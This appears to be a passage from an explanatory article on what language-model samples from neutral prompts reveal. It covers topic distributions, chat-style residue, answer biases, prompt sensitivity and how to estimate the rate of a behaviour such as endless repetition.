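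The topics also depend on which style of neutral prompt is used. Prompts that sounded like the start of an article led to more medicine and biology, while punctuation and conversational openings led mainly to mathematics and programming. Kwon and Zou write on their web page about the work that the distributions "persist across different prompts", which is correct for prompts of the same style: splitting the prompts at random within each style hardly changed the results. GPT-OSS's 27.1% for programming is an average over six styles with roughly equal numbers of prompts, so a different mixture would give a different figure.

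Samples generated without the template still come from a model trained for conversation, so they don't reveal what the model was like before that training. More than a quarter of the degenerate texts from GPT-OSS and Qwen contained phrases such as "let me know" or "feel free to", even though the prompts looked like raw text.

The topics a model writes about under neutral prompts also don't reliably indicate its abilities. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its texts, the lowest share of any model family, but Kwon and Zou point out that it does not necessarily do worse on legal benchmarks.

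The objection is much weaker when the question is whether a model can produce something at all. One working link to a private person's account shows that the model can output such a link, however odd the prompt. The objection is also weaker for behaviour that appears in response to ordinary requests. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to write a multiple-choice question with four options and mark the right one, as a teacher might. The models made "C" the correct answer far too often. In the opinion surveys, Jang and colleagues used the models as researchers already do, and the answers still varied too little.

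Even there, details of the prompt affect the answers. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", the most common answer was "up", but after they reordered the list, the most common answers were "left" and "right". Jang and colleagues used this sensitivity by shuffling the answer options and varying the wording of the survey questions from call to call, which reduced the error for the invented people by 21%. Much of the extra variety in those answers comes from the prompts, so a researcher who reports the result should count the shuffling as part of the model being tested.

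To estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use, one can draw prompts at random from the inputs that the system is likely to receive, and use the template and decoding settings that users will have. Neutral prompts are then weighted by how often they occur. Suppose that a model repeats itself endlessly after 10% of bare fragments and after 0.1% of ordinary requests. If one input in 1,000 is a bare fragment, the overall rate is about 0.11%, and most of that comes from ordinary requests. A developer who tested only fragments would overestimate the rate about ninetyfold. Fragments are still better for finding the fault, because 100 samples from them would almost certainly reveal it, while 100 samples from ordinary requests would miss it about nine times out of ten.
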